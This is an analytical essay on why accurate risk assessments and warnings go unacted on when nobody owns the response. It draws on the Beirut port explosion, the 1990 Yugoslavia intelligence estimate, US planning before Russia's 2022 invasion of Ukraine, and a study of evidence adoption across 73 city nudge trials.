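# Why risk assessments go unused when no decision-maker owns them

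## What it means for a risk assessment to be used, and to have an owner

A risk assessment is a structured judgement of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Intelligence agencies write them about wars, health ministries about epidemics, engineers about chemical plants and AI companies about their own models. They are meant to improve decisions, but often don't. An assessment can be correct, timely and understood by its reader, yet change nothing. A well-known example is the 1990 American intelligence estimate that foresaw the break-up of Yugoslavia. Scholars of armed conflict call this problem the warning–response gap. One explanation is that nobody with the power to act was obliged to respond. Comparing this explanation with its rivals requires clear definitions of "use" and "owner".

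### The warnings at Beirut

In October 2014 the port authorities in Beirut moved some 2,700 tons of ammonium nitrate, which is used in both fertiliser and explosives, from a leaking ship into a hangar a few hundred metres from homes. On 4 August 2020 it blew up and killed 218 people. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2021) traces the many official letters about the cargo. A customs official, Nehme Brax, warned on the day of unloading that the material could ignite and that the port had nowhere safe to keep it. He repeated the warning at least three times. Between December 2014 and December 2017 customs directors wrote at least six letters asking judges to let them sell the cargo or send it abroad. Each time the judge returned the letter for lack of jurisdiction. Five judicial sources told Human Rights Watch that customs had never needed a judge's permission.

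Senior officials gave similar answers. Tests put the nitrogen content at 34.7 per cent, above the 33.5 per cent at which Lebanese law requires the army to approve imports of the material. The army commander's chief of staff replied that the army did not need it. The then interior minister and the head of the General Security agency later said that they had known about the cargo but that it was outside their jurisdiction. President Michel Aoun received a written warning two weeks before the explosion. Karam (2020), in *Lebanon president says he knew of explosive chemicals at port in July*, reports that Aoun said he had told security officials to "do what is needed" and that he had no authority over the port.

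In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling described this problem as responsibility "so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost" (excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

Beirut is a less clear example than it first looks, though, because the Ministry of Public Works and Transport was responsible for the cargo on paper. In June 2014 a judge had ordered it to store the cargo somewhere suitable, under its own protection and with precautions. Later testimony is also a problem, because officials who might face prosecution have good reason to say that a matter was not theirs. Naharnet's *Bitar charges army's ex-chief of staff and three retired officers* (2026) describes the investigating judge charging four former officers in November 2026 over what they knew. The customs letters are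 better evidence, because officials wrote them, and judges sent them back, years before the disaster.

### Three kinds of use

Whether the Beirut warnings went "unused" depends on what counts as use. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) lists seven meanings of the word, but many later researchers distinguish only three. Use is instrumental when a finding changes a decision, as when a doctor switches treatments because of new evidence. It is conceptual when a finding changes how people think about a problem, even if no particular decision follows. It is symbolic when people cite a finding to justify a decision they have already made. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) adds another kind of symbolic use, in which an organisation collects information it doesn't intend to take seriously, sometimes to delay acting, and commissioning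 a risk assessment can serve that purpose.

Instrumental use is probably not the most common kind, though it is the kind most people have in mind. Among the Dutch local health officials in *Looking for interaction*, conceptual use was the most common. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004), in *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research*, surveyed 833 government officials and found that all three kinds played a significant part at once. Such surveys very likely undercount symbolic use, because policymakers may not admit to it or even notice it (*Looking both ways*). The National Research Council estimated that programmes with a formal evidence test accounted for about $1.2 billion of the $670 billion American budget for non-military discretionary programmes in 2011, or less than 0.2 per cent.

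So it is not unusual for a finding to change no decision, and one unheeded report proves little about why people ignored it. Conceptual use can still matter a lot over a decade or two, but it does not help much with a hazard that is already present, such as the chemicals in the hangar.

The standard remedy is to bring assessors and decision-makers closer together, but the results are more mixed than its advocates suggest. In the Dutch study, instrumental use rose when officials took part in the research, but so did symbolic use. *Organisational capacity and its relationship to research use* found a similar pattern in six Australian health policy agencies, where those best equipped to use research also used it more to defend decisions already taken. Closeness can also distort findings. Patton, in *Misuse*, cites the evaluation scholar Marvin Alkin on evaluators who soften negative results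 because a decision-maker suggested it.

### Ignored, or considered and rejected

A minister who reads a warning, weighs the consequences of acting and decides not to act has used the warning. That decision may be wrong, but making it is different from failing to consider the warning at all. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of how intelligence warnings succeed and fail, similarly holds that leaders may dismiss a warning "on substance" without the warning process having failed. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, for example, Israeli leaders had warning but hesitated to mobilise, partly because mobilising might push Egypt and Syria into preparing for war and partly because it would hurt the economy.

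A finding that someone considered and rejected can look the same from outside as one that nobody considered, because nothing happens in either case. Only a record of who considered the finding, when, and on what grounds shows the difference. Hassan Diab, Lebanon's prime minister, made clear which happened in his case. He learned of the ammonium nitrate by telephone on 3 June 2020, and told Human Rights Watch, "I then forgot about it, and nobody followed up." The army's reply to customs is harder to classify. It was prompt, written and reasoned, but the reason was that the army did not want the ammonium nitrate, which did not address the danger customs had raised.

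### Four tests of an owner

The International Organization for Standardization defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk", a definition reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*. It combines several requirements, and real cases tend to meet some but not others, so four separate tests are more useful.

An owner is named, meaning that an outsider could say in advance who it is. Packt's *Risk Ownership and Accountability*, a training text, insists on an individual employee because it holds that giving a risk to a department lets everyone in it avoid responsibility. A committee or a regulator can also count as a named owner, provided somebody has to sign for it. An owner is authorised, with the legal or managerial power to take the step that the finding calls for. An owner must also be resourced, because that power achieves little without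 money or staff. Packt's *Risk owners and control owners* recommends choosing a manager senior enough to provide the budget. An owner is also answerable, meaning that somebody else can demand to know what the owner did about the finding, or why the owner did nothing.

In the Beirut case, several people pass the first two tests. The ministry had its court order. The president could call a meeting of the Higher Defence Council, the country's top security body, on his own authority. But in Human Rights Watch's chronology, nobody asked the ministry what precautions it had taken until the State Security agency began investigating in 2020. The investigation led to an order to repair and guard the hangar. Workers who did not know what was inside carried out the repairs, which may have set off the explosion.

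The National Research Council argues that in almost all decisions, no single decision-maker has the independent power to apply a finding; people bargain, persuade and build coalitions. This is a serious objection to thinking about risk assessments in terms of owners. If the Council is right, a search for "the owner" will usually fail, whether the outcome is good or bad. The argument is persuasive as a description of policymaking, and it also suggests that owners rarely arise on their own and that somebody has to create them by rule, as some organisations do.

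### Five levels of force

Even a precise finding can leave readers unsure what to do about it. Bizjak, Kontić and Kontić (2022), in *Practical Opportunities to Improve the Impact of Health Risk Assessment*, asked professionals what should happen when exposure to a substance exceeds a guidance value. In three of their four groups, 38 per cent answered that the authorities should ban the substance or activity, and about a third answered that it was not clear what anyone should do. The sample was hand-picked, so the percentages are only a rough guide. But the confusion is plausible when assessors, in a phrase the study borrows, throw their results "over the fence" and leave others to work out the consequences.

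The rules around a finding vary in how much of that uncertainty they remove. The scale below ranks them by strength. It is specific to this report and is not an established standard.

| Level | What the rules require | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Nothing; anyone may read the finding | Things go on as before |
| 2. Delivered | The finding goes to a named recipient | Things go on as before, but a record shows who knew |
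| 3. Answered | The recipient must reply with reasons | The recipient has broken a rule |
| 4. Default action | A stated action follows unless someone overrides it on the record | The action goes ahead |
| 5. Gate | The activity waits until a named person or body accepts the finding | The activity stays stopped |

A finding that is only published or delivered is advisory, so the recipient may ignore it without giving reasons. Under a duty to reply, the recipient must answer, usually in writing and by a deadline, but may disagree. Default actions and approval gates make a finding binding because they change what the recipient may or must do. A default action normally takes effect when a measurable threshold the parties agreed in advance, called a trigger, is reached. The American census is nearly a pure example of this, since its count redistributes seats in Congress by formula and nobody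 has to be persuaded. At an approval gate, whoever approves also accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the precautions.

Giving an assessment more force, such as a duty to reply or a default action, does not make up for a missing owner. The Beirut judges answered customs every time, but they said customs had written to the wrong people. When a duty to reply falls on someone without authority, it can produce years of correct paperwork without a decision. More force is also not always better. The International Risk Governance Council's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2010) counts over-reaction as a failure alongside inaction, and false alarms waste money and erode trust. A mistaken finding does far more damage when it triggers a default action than when it is only posted on a website.

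Findings about artificial intelligence can sit anywhere on this scale. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, here mainly whether it could help cause severe harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which evaluation results call for which precautions, and who decides. A company might publish an evaluation result purely for information, or it might bind itself to hold back a model that crosses a threshold. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, coins the term "authoritative corrigibility" for something close to ownership, namely whether evidence can reach a body with the power to require a response and carry out a correction. The OECD, IMF and World Bank indicators it examines largely do not measure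 how such correction works.

### Where ownership fits in a failed warning

Ikani grades warnings on three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers whether analysts judged the threat accurately and early enough. The process dimension covers whether the warning travelled through the organisation to the right people. The political dimension covers how those people received it. Each dimension is graded separately on a five-step scale from full success to complete failure, so that good analysis is still recognised when the outcome is bad.

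Ikani rates American intelligence on Russian interference in the 2016 election a full success on analysis but a significant failure on process. The agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's network. That September, an FBI agent called the committee's switchboard and asked for the cybersecurity team. The committee didn't have one, so the operator transferred him to the general help desk. Full co-operation took another nine months. The European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 rate as a near success on process but a significant failure on politics. The foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden took their warnings directly to the EU's highest foreign-policy forum, where colleagues regarded them as hawks. The third case, the United Kingdom before Covid-19, rates poorly on analysis, process and politics.

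This scheme splits ownership between two dimensions, process and politics, instead of giving it one of its own. Under process, a warning has to reach "decision-makers able to act", and under politics, Ikani lists unclear responsibilities among the causes of significant failure. The split makes sense because sometimes the person with the warning cannot find anyone whose job it is to handle it, as with the help desk, and other times the warning reaches someone powerful who thinks it is another person's job, as with Lebanon's president.

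The grades are one scholar's interpretation of 23 public records about cases chosen to illustrate the scheme, so they cannot show how common either problem is. Ikani's definition of success also doesn't require instrumental use. Ikani counts Washington's warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 as a success because American leaders accepted them, although the invasion went ahead.

### The rival explanations

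Five other explanations could account for an assessment that changes nothing, and Beirut offers some support for most of them.

- The analysis was poor, or lost something on the way. In 2014 transport officials told the state's lawyers about the danger of the ship sinking with its cargo, and left out that the cargo could explode on land. State Security's July 2020 report to the president and prime minister omitted its own investigator's warning of "a huge explosion with catastrophic consequences".
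- The recipient did not believe it. This is the main story of the Crimea warnings. At Beirut the evidence is thin: Diab said that he had not realised how explosive the material was, but the report in front of him said so.
- The recipient had too much else to deal with. "There are disasters every day," Diab told Human Rights Watch. Aoun, when a reporter asked whether he should have followed up, replied: "Do you know how many problems have been accumulating?"
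- There was no available remedy. This one looks weak at Beirut. Customs could have sold or re-exported the cargo, and after the explosion the army removed and safely destroyed 4,350 kilograms of ammonium nitrate from the port, admittedly a tiny fraction of what had been in the hangar.
- Acting would have hurt somebody's interests. Human Rights Watch sets the whole affair against longstanding corruption at the port. Before Crimea, several EU governments with strong economic ties to Russia, Germany and Italy among them, resisted the warnings.

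These explanations overlap with missing ownership, so they are hard to separate from it. Busy officials deal first with whatever they will soon be asked about, so when they are overloaded, they are most likely to neglect findings that nobody has to answer. People who profit from inaction may also prefer to keep responsibilities vague. IRGC lists dispersed responsibilities as just one of 23 common deficits in handling risk, alongside weak organisational capacity and conflicts of interest.

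The ownership explanation makes one prediction of its own. If two findings are equally sound, equally believed by their readers and equally easy to act on, the one that somebody is required to answer should lead to action more often. Such pairs are rare in the historical record. The closest substitute is a case in which the analysis was sound and the right people read it, because this rules out poor analysis and leaves fewer explanations to separate.

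## Intelligence warnings that were accurate, read and not acted on

In October 1990 American intelligence agencies correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break up violently. Senior officials in Washington knew about the forecast, but American policy did not change. Because the forecast was accurate, poor analysis cannot explain the inaction. *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) reconstructs the episode from declassified estimates, oral histories and interviews with the officials involved.

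### An estimate no policymaker asked for

A National Intelligence Estimate is a formal joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies. Senior policymakers or Congress sometimes request one, but neither requested the estimate on Yugoslavia. Marten van Heuven, the National Intelligence Officer for Europe, who led estimates on the region, commissioned it himself in spring 1990. He had held a conference on Eastern Europe the previous November, and its report contained a short passage about "a considerable danger of chaos and civil war" in Yugoslavia, which struck him as unlike anything else happening in Europe.

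The first drafter concluded that the Yugoslavs would "muddle through" because the prospect of collapse was so dark that they, especially the army's officers, would prevent it. Van Heuven had visited Belgrade in the meantime and no longer believed this, so he gave the job to a different drafter. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the intelligence staffs of the Army and Air Force all worked on the final version. Any of them could have recorded a dissent in a footnote, but none did.

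The analysts predicted, with unusual bluntness, that Yugoslavia would stop working as a federal state within a year and would probably be gone within two, and that economic reform would not save it. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence eight months later. The analysts also made mistakes. They expected the worst fighting in Kosovo, where it did not break out, they underestimated how soon civil war would come, and they gave Bosnia only a paragraph.

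The drafters also left out two things a policymaker might have looked for: an assessment of what the break-up would mean for American interests, and policy options. Many earlier estimates on Yugoslavia, including one from 1983, had a section on the implications for American interests. The drafters thought that options fell outside their task, and they wrote that the United States would have little capacity to preserve Yugoslav unity.

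### How officials reacted

Warren Zimmermann, the American ambassador in Belgrade, feared that the forecast would fulfil itself by discouraging American efforts to prevent the worst. Van Heuven recalled that working-level staff in the State Department's European bureau took the estimate seriously, while policy-level officials called it overblown. David Gompert, who ran European affairs at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign-policy staff, said that it "basically confirmed what I already knew". Treverton and Miles treat such memories with some caution, because by late 1991 events had made the estimate look obvious.

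James Dobbins, then the State Department's acting assistant secretary for European affairs, said that with a crisis a year away and others already under way, officials would have looked at the estimate and thought, "Yes, that's a problem we'll have to deal with later."

Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state, visited Yugoslavia in February 1990 and came back with a grim assessment. Gompert, at the National Security Council (NSC), prompted the State Department to tell its embassies across Europe to warn their host governments about Yugoslavia. The French and British were dismissive, and European governments urged Washington to hold off at least until the Serbian elections that December. Robert Hutchings, Gompert's NSC colleague, wrote that the staff reluctantly agreed to wait, which he called "a mistake".

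American officials also came to regard Yugoslavia as Europe's problem, largely because the Europeans told them it was. One senior official admitted that after the Gulf War "the Europeans gave us a good excuse not to get involved". Washington left the matter to European governments even though its own analysts had already written that those governments had some leverage over Yugoslavia and would not use it.

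### Four lessons, and a fifth explanation

Treverton and Miles draw four lessons.

- Analysts have to engage with policymakers and understand their priorities if a warning is to lead to action. Hutchings thought the estimate would have been better if its drafters had asked officials what they were thinking.
- Policymakers who are experts on a subject may be especially resistant to warnings about it. Eagleburger had been ambassador in Belgrade, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had been an air attaché there.
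- Officials are more likely to act on a warning that includes opportunities. Dobbins wanted to know where the "pressure points" were. Without them, he said, "You might as well send it straight to the outbox."
- Policymakers read intelligence through the popular ideas of their time. For forty years Yugoslavia had mattered as a buffer against the Soviet Union, and with that threat fading it seemed to matter much less.

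Treverton and Miles do not include missing ownership in this list. The inference that the estimate failed because nobody had to respond to it rests on three facts in their evidence. No policymaker had asked the question, so nobody was waiting for the answer. Officials could put the matter off without explaining why. And the people who wanted to act lacked the authority. Some officials at the senior working level believed that American interests justified very active steps, but could not convince their superiors. Even Dennis Ross, the State Department's director of policy planning, found it "very hard" to interest Secretary of State James Baker.

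The overload that officials cited as an explanation was certainly real. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the week after the estimate appeared President George H. W. Bush approved a sweeping commitment of American forces to the Gulf. The administration was also trying to keep the Soviet Union together. Overload explains why Baker did not want to think about Yugoslavia, but it is a weaker explanation of why nobody below him received a mandate to do so, since several capable people were already worried and reading the reports.

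It is harder to judge whether officials disbelieved the warning. Richard Cheney, then defence secretary, remembered an "immediate gut reaction" that Yugoslavia could not be allowed to break up, which sounds like wishful thinking. But Gompert denied that his colleagues listened selectively, and Eagleburger's gloomy trip is hard to reconcile with the idea that he could not accept bad news. Robert Gates, then Scowcroft's deputy, said that the experts saw the roots of the conflict all too well and thought there was almost no chance of fixing it. By his account, they were pessimistic about the remedy rather than doubtful of the forecast.

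The most serious rival explanation is that decision-makers had no attractive option. Gompert said that he needed "some course of action the consequences of which would not be horrible", and nobody offered him one. Cheney judged that the region was not vital enough to justify military intervention, and he still thought so a decade later. If that judgement was decisive, the Cabinet considered the danger and declined to act, which in Ikani's terms is a dismissal on substance. A formal duty to reply would then have produced a letter explaining the decision, but perhaps no other change.

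Even so, some work did not depend on sending troops. Hutchings suggested that a better intelligence product would have reported that Yugoslavia was finished and then set out scenarios for managing its dissolution. The White House kept insisting that the country should stay together, and Baker was still arguing for this in Belgrade in June 1991. Weak interest and bad options probably explain most of the reluctance among senior officials. The lack of an owner better explains why there was no contingency plan, because planning would have taken few resources, some staff wanted action, and nobody had to answer for the lack of one.

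### Who is to blame for an unheeded warning

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that major intelligence failures come mainly from leaders' psychology, and much less from analysts' failure to detect the relevant data. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He also argued that reorganisation cannot cure this, because every popular remedy either takes time that leaders do not have or creates a new problem while solving an old one. In one of his examples, which concerns false alarms, the Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had wrongly expected an attack in May, and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers.

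Betts's argument directly challenges the appointment of an owner, since that is also an organisational remedy, but part of it doesn't apply. The remedies he lists, which include worst-case analysis, devil's advocates, merged agencies and incentives for analysts, aim to improve the analysis or open the leader's mind. None of them obliges anybody to respond. His point about time is harder to answer. Even as a junior member of the NSC staff, Betts never managed to read all the intelligence relevant to his work. If every estimate required a reply, officials would answer most of them with a form letter.

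In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask why policymakers accept some warnings but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. They treat the problem as one of persuasion. This challenges accounts that blame a lack of receptivity or political will, since a general resistance to bad news would not explain why some warnings succeed. On this view, the source and content of a warning also matter, and warners can learn to be more persuasive.

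They define a warning's success by how far it gets policymakers to pay more attention, change their attitudes and mobilise for preventive action. The Yugoslavia estimate drew some attention, changed attitudes little and led to no mobilisation. Persuasion explains changes in attention and attitudes well, but it explains mobilisation less completely, because officials who are already persuaded, as Hutchings and Ross were, may still have no power to act.

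Henry Kissinger reportedly complained to an intelligence official, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviews a collection of 16 case studies whose editors, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, suggest that it is too much to expect intelligence services to convince decision-makers as well as warn them. They regard warning as a "joint venture" in which the services detect the threat and alert decision-makers, who then respond. On this view, failing to respond is a separate failure from failing to warn.

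In one of their cases, a government acted on analysts' vague, long-range warning that hostile states might acquire sensitive technology by buying companies. It set up a legal framework for blocking such sales, which it later used after receiving a specific warning about a firm with Russian connections. Officials had taken advantage of the lead time to decide who could act and with what powers, whereas Dobbins and his colleagues had put Yugoslavia aside because the danger was still a year off.

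### The warning about Ukraine, and the team that planned for it

In mid-October 2021, President Joe Biden's advisers briefed him in the Oval Office on Russian preparations to invade Ukraine. According to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), they drew on intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images, and described an attack on several fronts with Kyiv as a main target. Some people in the administration thought Russia was bluffing. Biden nevertheless set three priorities: help Ukraine defend itself, keep NATO united and avoid a war with Russia.

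Within weeks, the White House had put one official in charge of planning. *War in Ukraine* (Hoffman, 2025), a review that draws on a chapter by the NSC official Alexander Bick, reports that staff proposed a "tiger team", a small group drawn from several agencies, and that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, approved its charter. In November, Sullivan asked Bick to lead the team, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Hot Air's *Inside the White House preparations for a Russian invasion* (2022). Bick brought in the departments of Defense, State, Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security. The original Post report, *Inside the White House Preparations for a Russian Invasion* (Nakashima and Parker, 2022), describes two exercises lasting several hours, one with Cabinet officials, and a playbook of responses from the first day of an invasion through its first two weeks.

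Bick's team did not own the whole response, since only the president and his Cabinet could approve sanctions or send weapons. But it had a named leader, staff from the relevant departments and a superior who expected results. Treverton and Miles describe no comparable team in 1990. Bick judged that the team kept alive ideas that "otherwise would have languished as agency leadership prioritized near-term demands". He led the team, so he is not a neutral judge, but the near-term demands he describes are the same pressure that had pushed Yugoslavia off the agenda.

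The planners also started before everyone agreed. *The Phone Call* (Taipei Times, 2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, reports that Biden said it was time to start planning whether or not the intelligence was right. Jones describes a similar arrangement with sceptical NATO members. After a month of briefings, the two camps agreed to differ about the analysis and to begin planning in case it proved correct. An organisation that can do this needs far less persuasion, because sceptics can agree to prepare without accepting the forecast.

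The warning did not stop Russia from invading. Biden had sent William Burns, the CIA director, to Moscow in November to spell out the consequences, and Burns came home more worried than he had left. Analysts could not give a reliable date for the attack. After one predicted day passed quietly, the administration moved to vaguer ranges and then stopped naming dates. Jones credits the public release of intelligence with delaying the invasion, but argues this largely from a military theory about how uncertainty slows an opponent. It is easier to show that the warning gave governments time to prepare, since several of them agreed on economic sanctions days before the attack.

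A warning that has an owner can go just as unused as one that has none, if the owner does not believe it or thinks acting on it would do more harm. Ukraine is the clearest example. President Volodymyr Zelensky had all the power he needed to prepare the country, but he spent months dismissing the warnings. He feared that talk of war would cause a panic and wreck the economy, which he suspected was Russia's real aim. Soon after the invasion, Abdalla, Davies and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* that the warning had left both Ukraine and the West forearmed. The later interviews support a harsher view of Ukraine's political leadership, and describe military and intelligence officials making limited preparations without the president's knowledge.

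American planners also misjudged the war, expecting Russia to win quickly. When Oleksii Reznikov, the Ukrainian defence minister, asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons in November 2021, officials there turned him down. Reznikov compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live: "You'll offer them pity, but you won't give them expensive medicines." CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* describes expert judgements of the two armies as "wildly at variance with reality". Bick also admitted to failures of imagination in his team. Assigning people to plan for a finding does not correct its errors, and may build them into the plan.

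The comparison with 1990 is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of having a team. A Russian attack near NATO's borders obviously affected American interests, whereas Yugoslavia's importance was shrinking. Biden had handled Ukraine personally as vice-president. Several of his officials remembered being caught off guard by the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and the chaotic withdrawal from Kabul in the summer of 2021 had just shown the harm poor planning could do. Any of these could have led the administration both to create the team and to respond as it did. No standing rule required Sullivan to approve the team, and Hoffman asks how to make such processes permanent, so that each new administration does not have to suffer the same harm to learn the same lesson.

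### The case for keeping analysts at a distance

If warnings fail because analysts and decision-makers are too far apart, the obvious remedy is to bring them together, which American intelligence has argued about for decades. The model named after Sherman Kent, a founding figure of CIA analysis, keeps analysts separate from policymakers so that policy does not shape the analysis. The model named after Robert Gates, the same official who had studied the southern Slavs, has analysts work closely with policymakers so that their analysis is relevant. Treverton and Miles lean towards the Gates model. Kent himself was less strict than the model that bears his name, and warned that analysts who shut themselves away could catch a "sickness of irresponsibility".

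Van Heuven defended leaving policy options out of the estimate. He said that adding them would probably have cost his drafters their unanimity and "destroyed the estimate by overloading it". This is plausible, because the six organisations that agreed on what would happen to Yugoslavia might well have disagreed about what America should do, and an estimate full of dissents is easier to dismiss.

People who warn against closeness between intelligence analysts and policymakers usually cite the estimate on Iraq's weapons that Congress received in October 2002. In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the political scientist Joshua Rovner describes how analysts hardened their judgements that year. They wrote that Iraq held between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents, though no earlier estimate had exceeded 100 tons. They based the new upper figure on the size of Iraq's stockpile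 before the 1991 Gulf War, not on new information. They also stated for the first time that Iraq definitely possessed biological weapons. Their judgement that Iraq could produce such weapons without outside help rested on a defector with questionable motives and an article in a scientific journal.

Three days later the CIA released a public version without qualifiers such as "we judge". United Nations inspectors then returned to Iraq and found no sign of revived weapons programmes, but neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reconsidered their conclusions. Because they had stated those conclusions publicly, they could not change them without admitting an error. Policymakers had mostly put pressure on the agencies indirectly, by repeatedly asking the same questions until some analysts suspected that they wanted a particular answer.

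Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, attributes politicisation, the manipulation of estimates to reflect policy preferences, mainly to leaders' policy commitments rather than to their closeness to intelligence agencies. In his "oversell" model, leaders who have committed themselves to a controversial policy press the agencies to support it publicly, because secret sources make intelligence uniquely persuasive. He tests the model on three pairs of cases and finds explanations based on organisations or individuals "less satisfying".

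The Vietnam cases are especially informative because Lyndon Johnson's administration first ignored intelligence and later politicised it. Iraq followed a similar course. Policymakers tolerated or ignored contrary views until the summer of 2002, then began pressing analysts to join the consensus. A fixed degree of closeness between analysts and policymakers cannot explain either change. But six episodes are not many, and closeness may still give leaders a way to apply pressure once they have a reason to.

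The Ukraine arrangement suggests a way around part of the dispute. The intelligence agencies estimated what Russia would do, and a separate team that included intelligence experts worked out what America could do about it. The same division of labour in 1990 would have given Gompert his options and let van Heuven keep his unanimity.

A stronger duty to respond to intelligence would not remove the danger Rovner describes, that leaders will bend it, and could make that danger worse. Rovner argues that leaders who have "no legal or procedural obligation" to pay attention to intelligence still bend it because they want its authority for a public argument. An obligation to act would give them another motive, because a minister who must act on an unwelcome estimate, or explain in writing why not, has much more to gain from a softer draft than one who can shelve it. Whoever owns the response therefore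 should not also control the text of the finding.

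## Whether a finding enters a decision that is already being made

The American warnings about Yugoslavia and Ukraine differed in too many ways to show how much it helps to put somebody in charge of responding. City governments provide a better comparison, because many have tested small changes under similar conditions and researchers can count the changes that lasted. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 such tests in 30 American cities. The strength of the evidence hardly predicted whether a city kept a change. Having an existing routine that the change could fit into mattered far more.

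### Seventy-three trials in thirty cities

The North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team is a "nudge unit", a group that uses behavioural science to design small, cheap changes to how governments communicate. Between 2015 and 2019 it ran randomised controlled trials with city departments, randomly assigning residents to receive different versions of a letter, email or text message. In one trial, it compared a city's usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler one by counting how many people paid within three months. Other trials tested reminders for police applicants to attend an examination, or messages urging people to have a free annual medical check.

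The conditions for using the evidence were about as good as they could be. City staff helped write the messages, legal and communications teams approved them in advance, and the results came from the city's own residents. Afterwards, the unit gave each department a short, non-technical report and a presentation. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15 to 17 per cent.

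Over a year from March 2021, the researchers contacted every department involved and learned what had happened after all 73 trials. They counted a change as adopted if the department had since used at least one of the new versions. Cities had adopted a change after 20 of the trials, or 27 per cent. Poor memory does not seem to explain why they didn't adopt more. Staff said they remembered the results in 15 cases, and they were right in 14 of those.

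| What differed between trials | Adoption without it | Adoption with it |
|---|---|---|
| A positive, statistically significant result (compared with a zero or negative one) | 25% | 30% |
| An effect in the largest third (compared with the smallest third) | 17% | 38% |
| A city of above-median population | 22% | 32% |
| A certificate as a "data-driven" city | 24% | 30% |
| A staff member from the trial still in the department | 19% | 33% |
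| A message the city was already sending before the trial | 12% | 67% |

Cities adopted the change in 14 of the 21 trials that altered an existing message, but in only 6 of the 52 that introduced a new one. This gap, shown in the last row, is the only one too large to explain by chance.

Before publishing, the researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics but also nudge-unit staff and government workers, to predict the results. The average forecast for overall adoption, 32 per cent, was close, but the forecasters were largely wrong about why cities often fail to use good evidence. They expected an existing message to make a difference of only 11 percentage points, when the real figure was 55. Government workers came somewhat closer, predicting 22 points. The forecasters also expected the size of the effect to matter more than it did.

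### Whether to send anything, and what to say

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia, the tendency of an organisation to carry on with what it already does. They divide adoption into two steps. The city first decides whether to send any message, which takes staff time and organisation, and then decides what the message should say, which takes much less. If a letter already goes out every year, the first step takes almost no effort and the city only has to settle the wording. If the letter existed only for the trial, somebody has to set up a process for sending it again.

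If this model is right, a city that doesn't adopt a new message should be sending no message at all, rather than one with different wording. That was true in every case. Evidence should also matter more when a city is sending a message anyway. Among the trials that altered existing messages, cities adopted 90 per cent of the changes with statistically significant benefits and 45 per cent of the others. When a trial had tested several versions and the city adopted one, it picked the most effective in five cases out of six.

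In a brief with the same title, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) report that cities adopted 10 of the 33 changes with significant benefits. Given the 90 per cent rate, nine of those ten must have been changes to existing messages. That leaves one adoption among the 23 new messages that had worked. Two of the new messages that cities did not keep had improved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points. These counts are small enough that a few different decisions would change the percentages noticeably, but they suggest that officials could tell good results from bad ones and used the good ones when they had a letter to revise.

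If cities had adopted every change with a positive estimate in the trials, outcomes would have improved by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The changes they did adopt improved outcomes by 0.89 points, about a third as much.

### Money, capacity and prior beliefs

The researchers did not assign existing messages at random, so something else about those trials might explain the result. Funding is probably not the explanation. An existing letter already has a budget for paper and postage, but the gap was nearly the same for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send.

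Better-run cities might both send more messages and make better use of evidence, so the researchers compared trials within the same city. The gap remained, though this comparison depends on ten cities that had trials of both kinds. With further controls for policy area, medium and staff seniority, the estimated gap was 60 points.

Differences between departments are harder to rule out. The researchers roughly measured each department's capacity by counting the forms on its website and how often it updated them. Departments in the trials looked much like their counterparts in similar cities, but those with existing messages were somewhat more likely to post any forms, so they may communicate more in general.

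Officials might also have had more faith from the start in changes to existing messages than in new messages. DellaVigna and colleagues think this unlikely, because a new message takes more work to test and a city would probably test one only if it had high hopes for it. The argument is reasonable, but they had no direct measure of what officials believed beforehand.

Counting only the tested message may also understate what cities learned. Some departments used similar wording elsewhere or later ran their own trials. One city stopped texting reminders about the hearings in its trial but began sending similar texts about citations. The researchers found this broader kind of adoption in 22 per cent of cases. It was no more likely where a message already existed, but it was more common after statistically significant results. This resembles conceptual use, though the evidence comes from what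 staff happened to mention.

### What city staff said would help

Inertia describes what happened but doesn't fully explain it. A new letter might lapse because nobody remembers it, nobody has time, or no manager cares. The researchers therefore asked staff to rate seven kinds of help on a scale from one to five. The answers covered 25 trials in which a city had not adopted a promising change, and 45 officials in other cities also responded.

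Both groups ranked priority from key decision-makers first, followed by technical support, training, extra staff and money. Reminders and stronger evidence came last. One respondent explained that evaluation was extra to people's regular jobs, so it became a lower priority "if it's not part of what their manager expects them to do."

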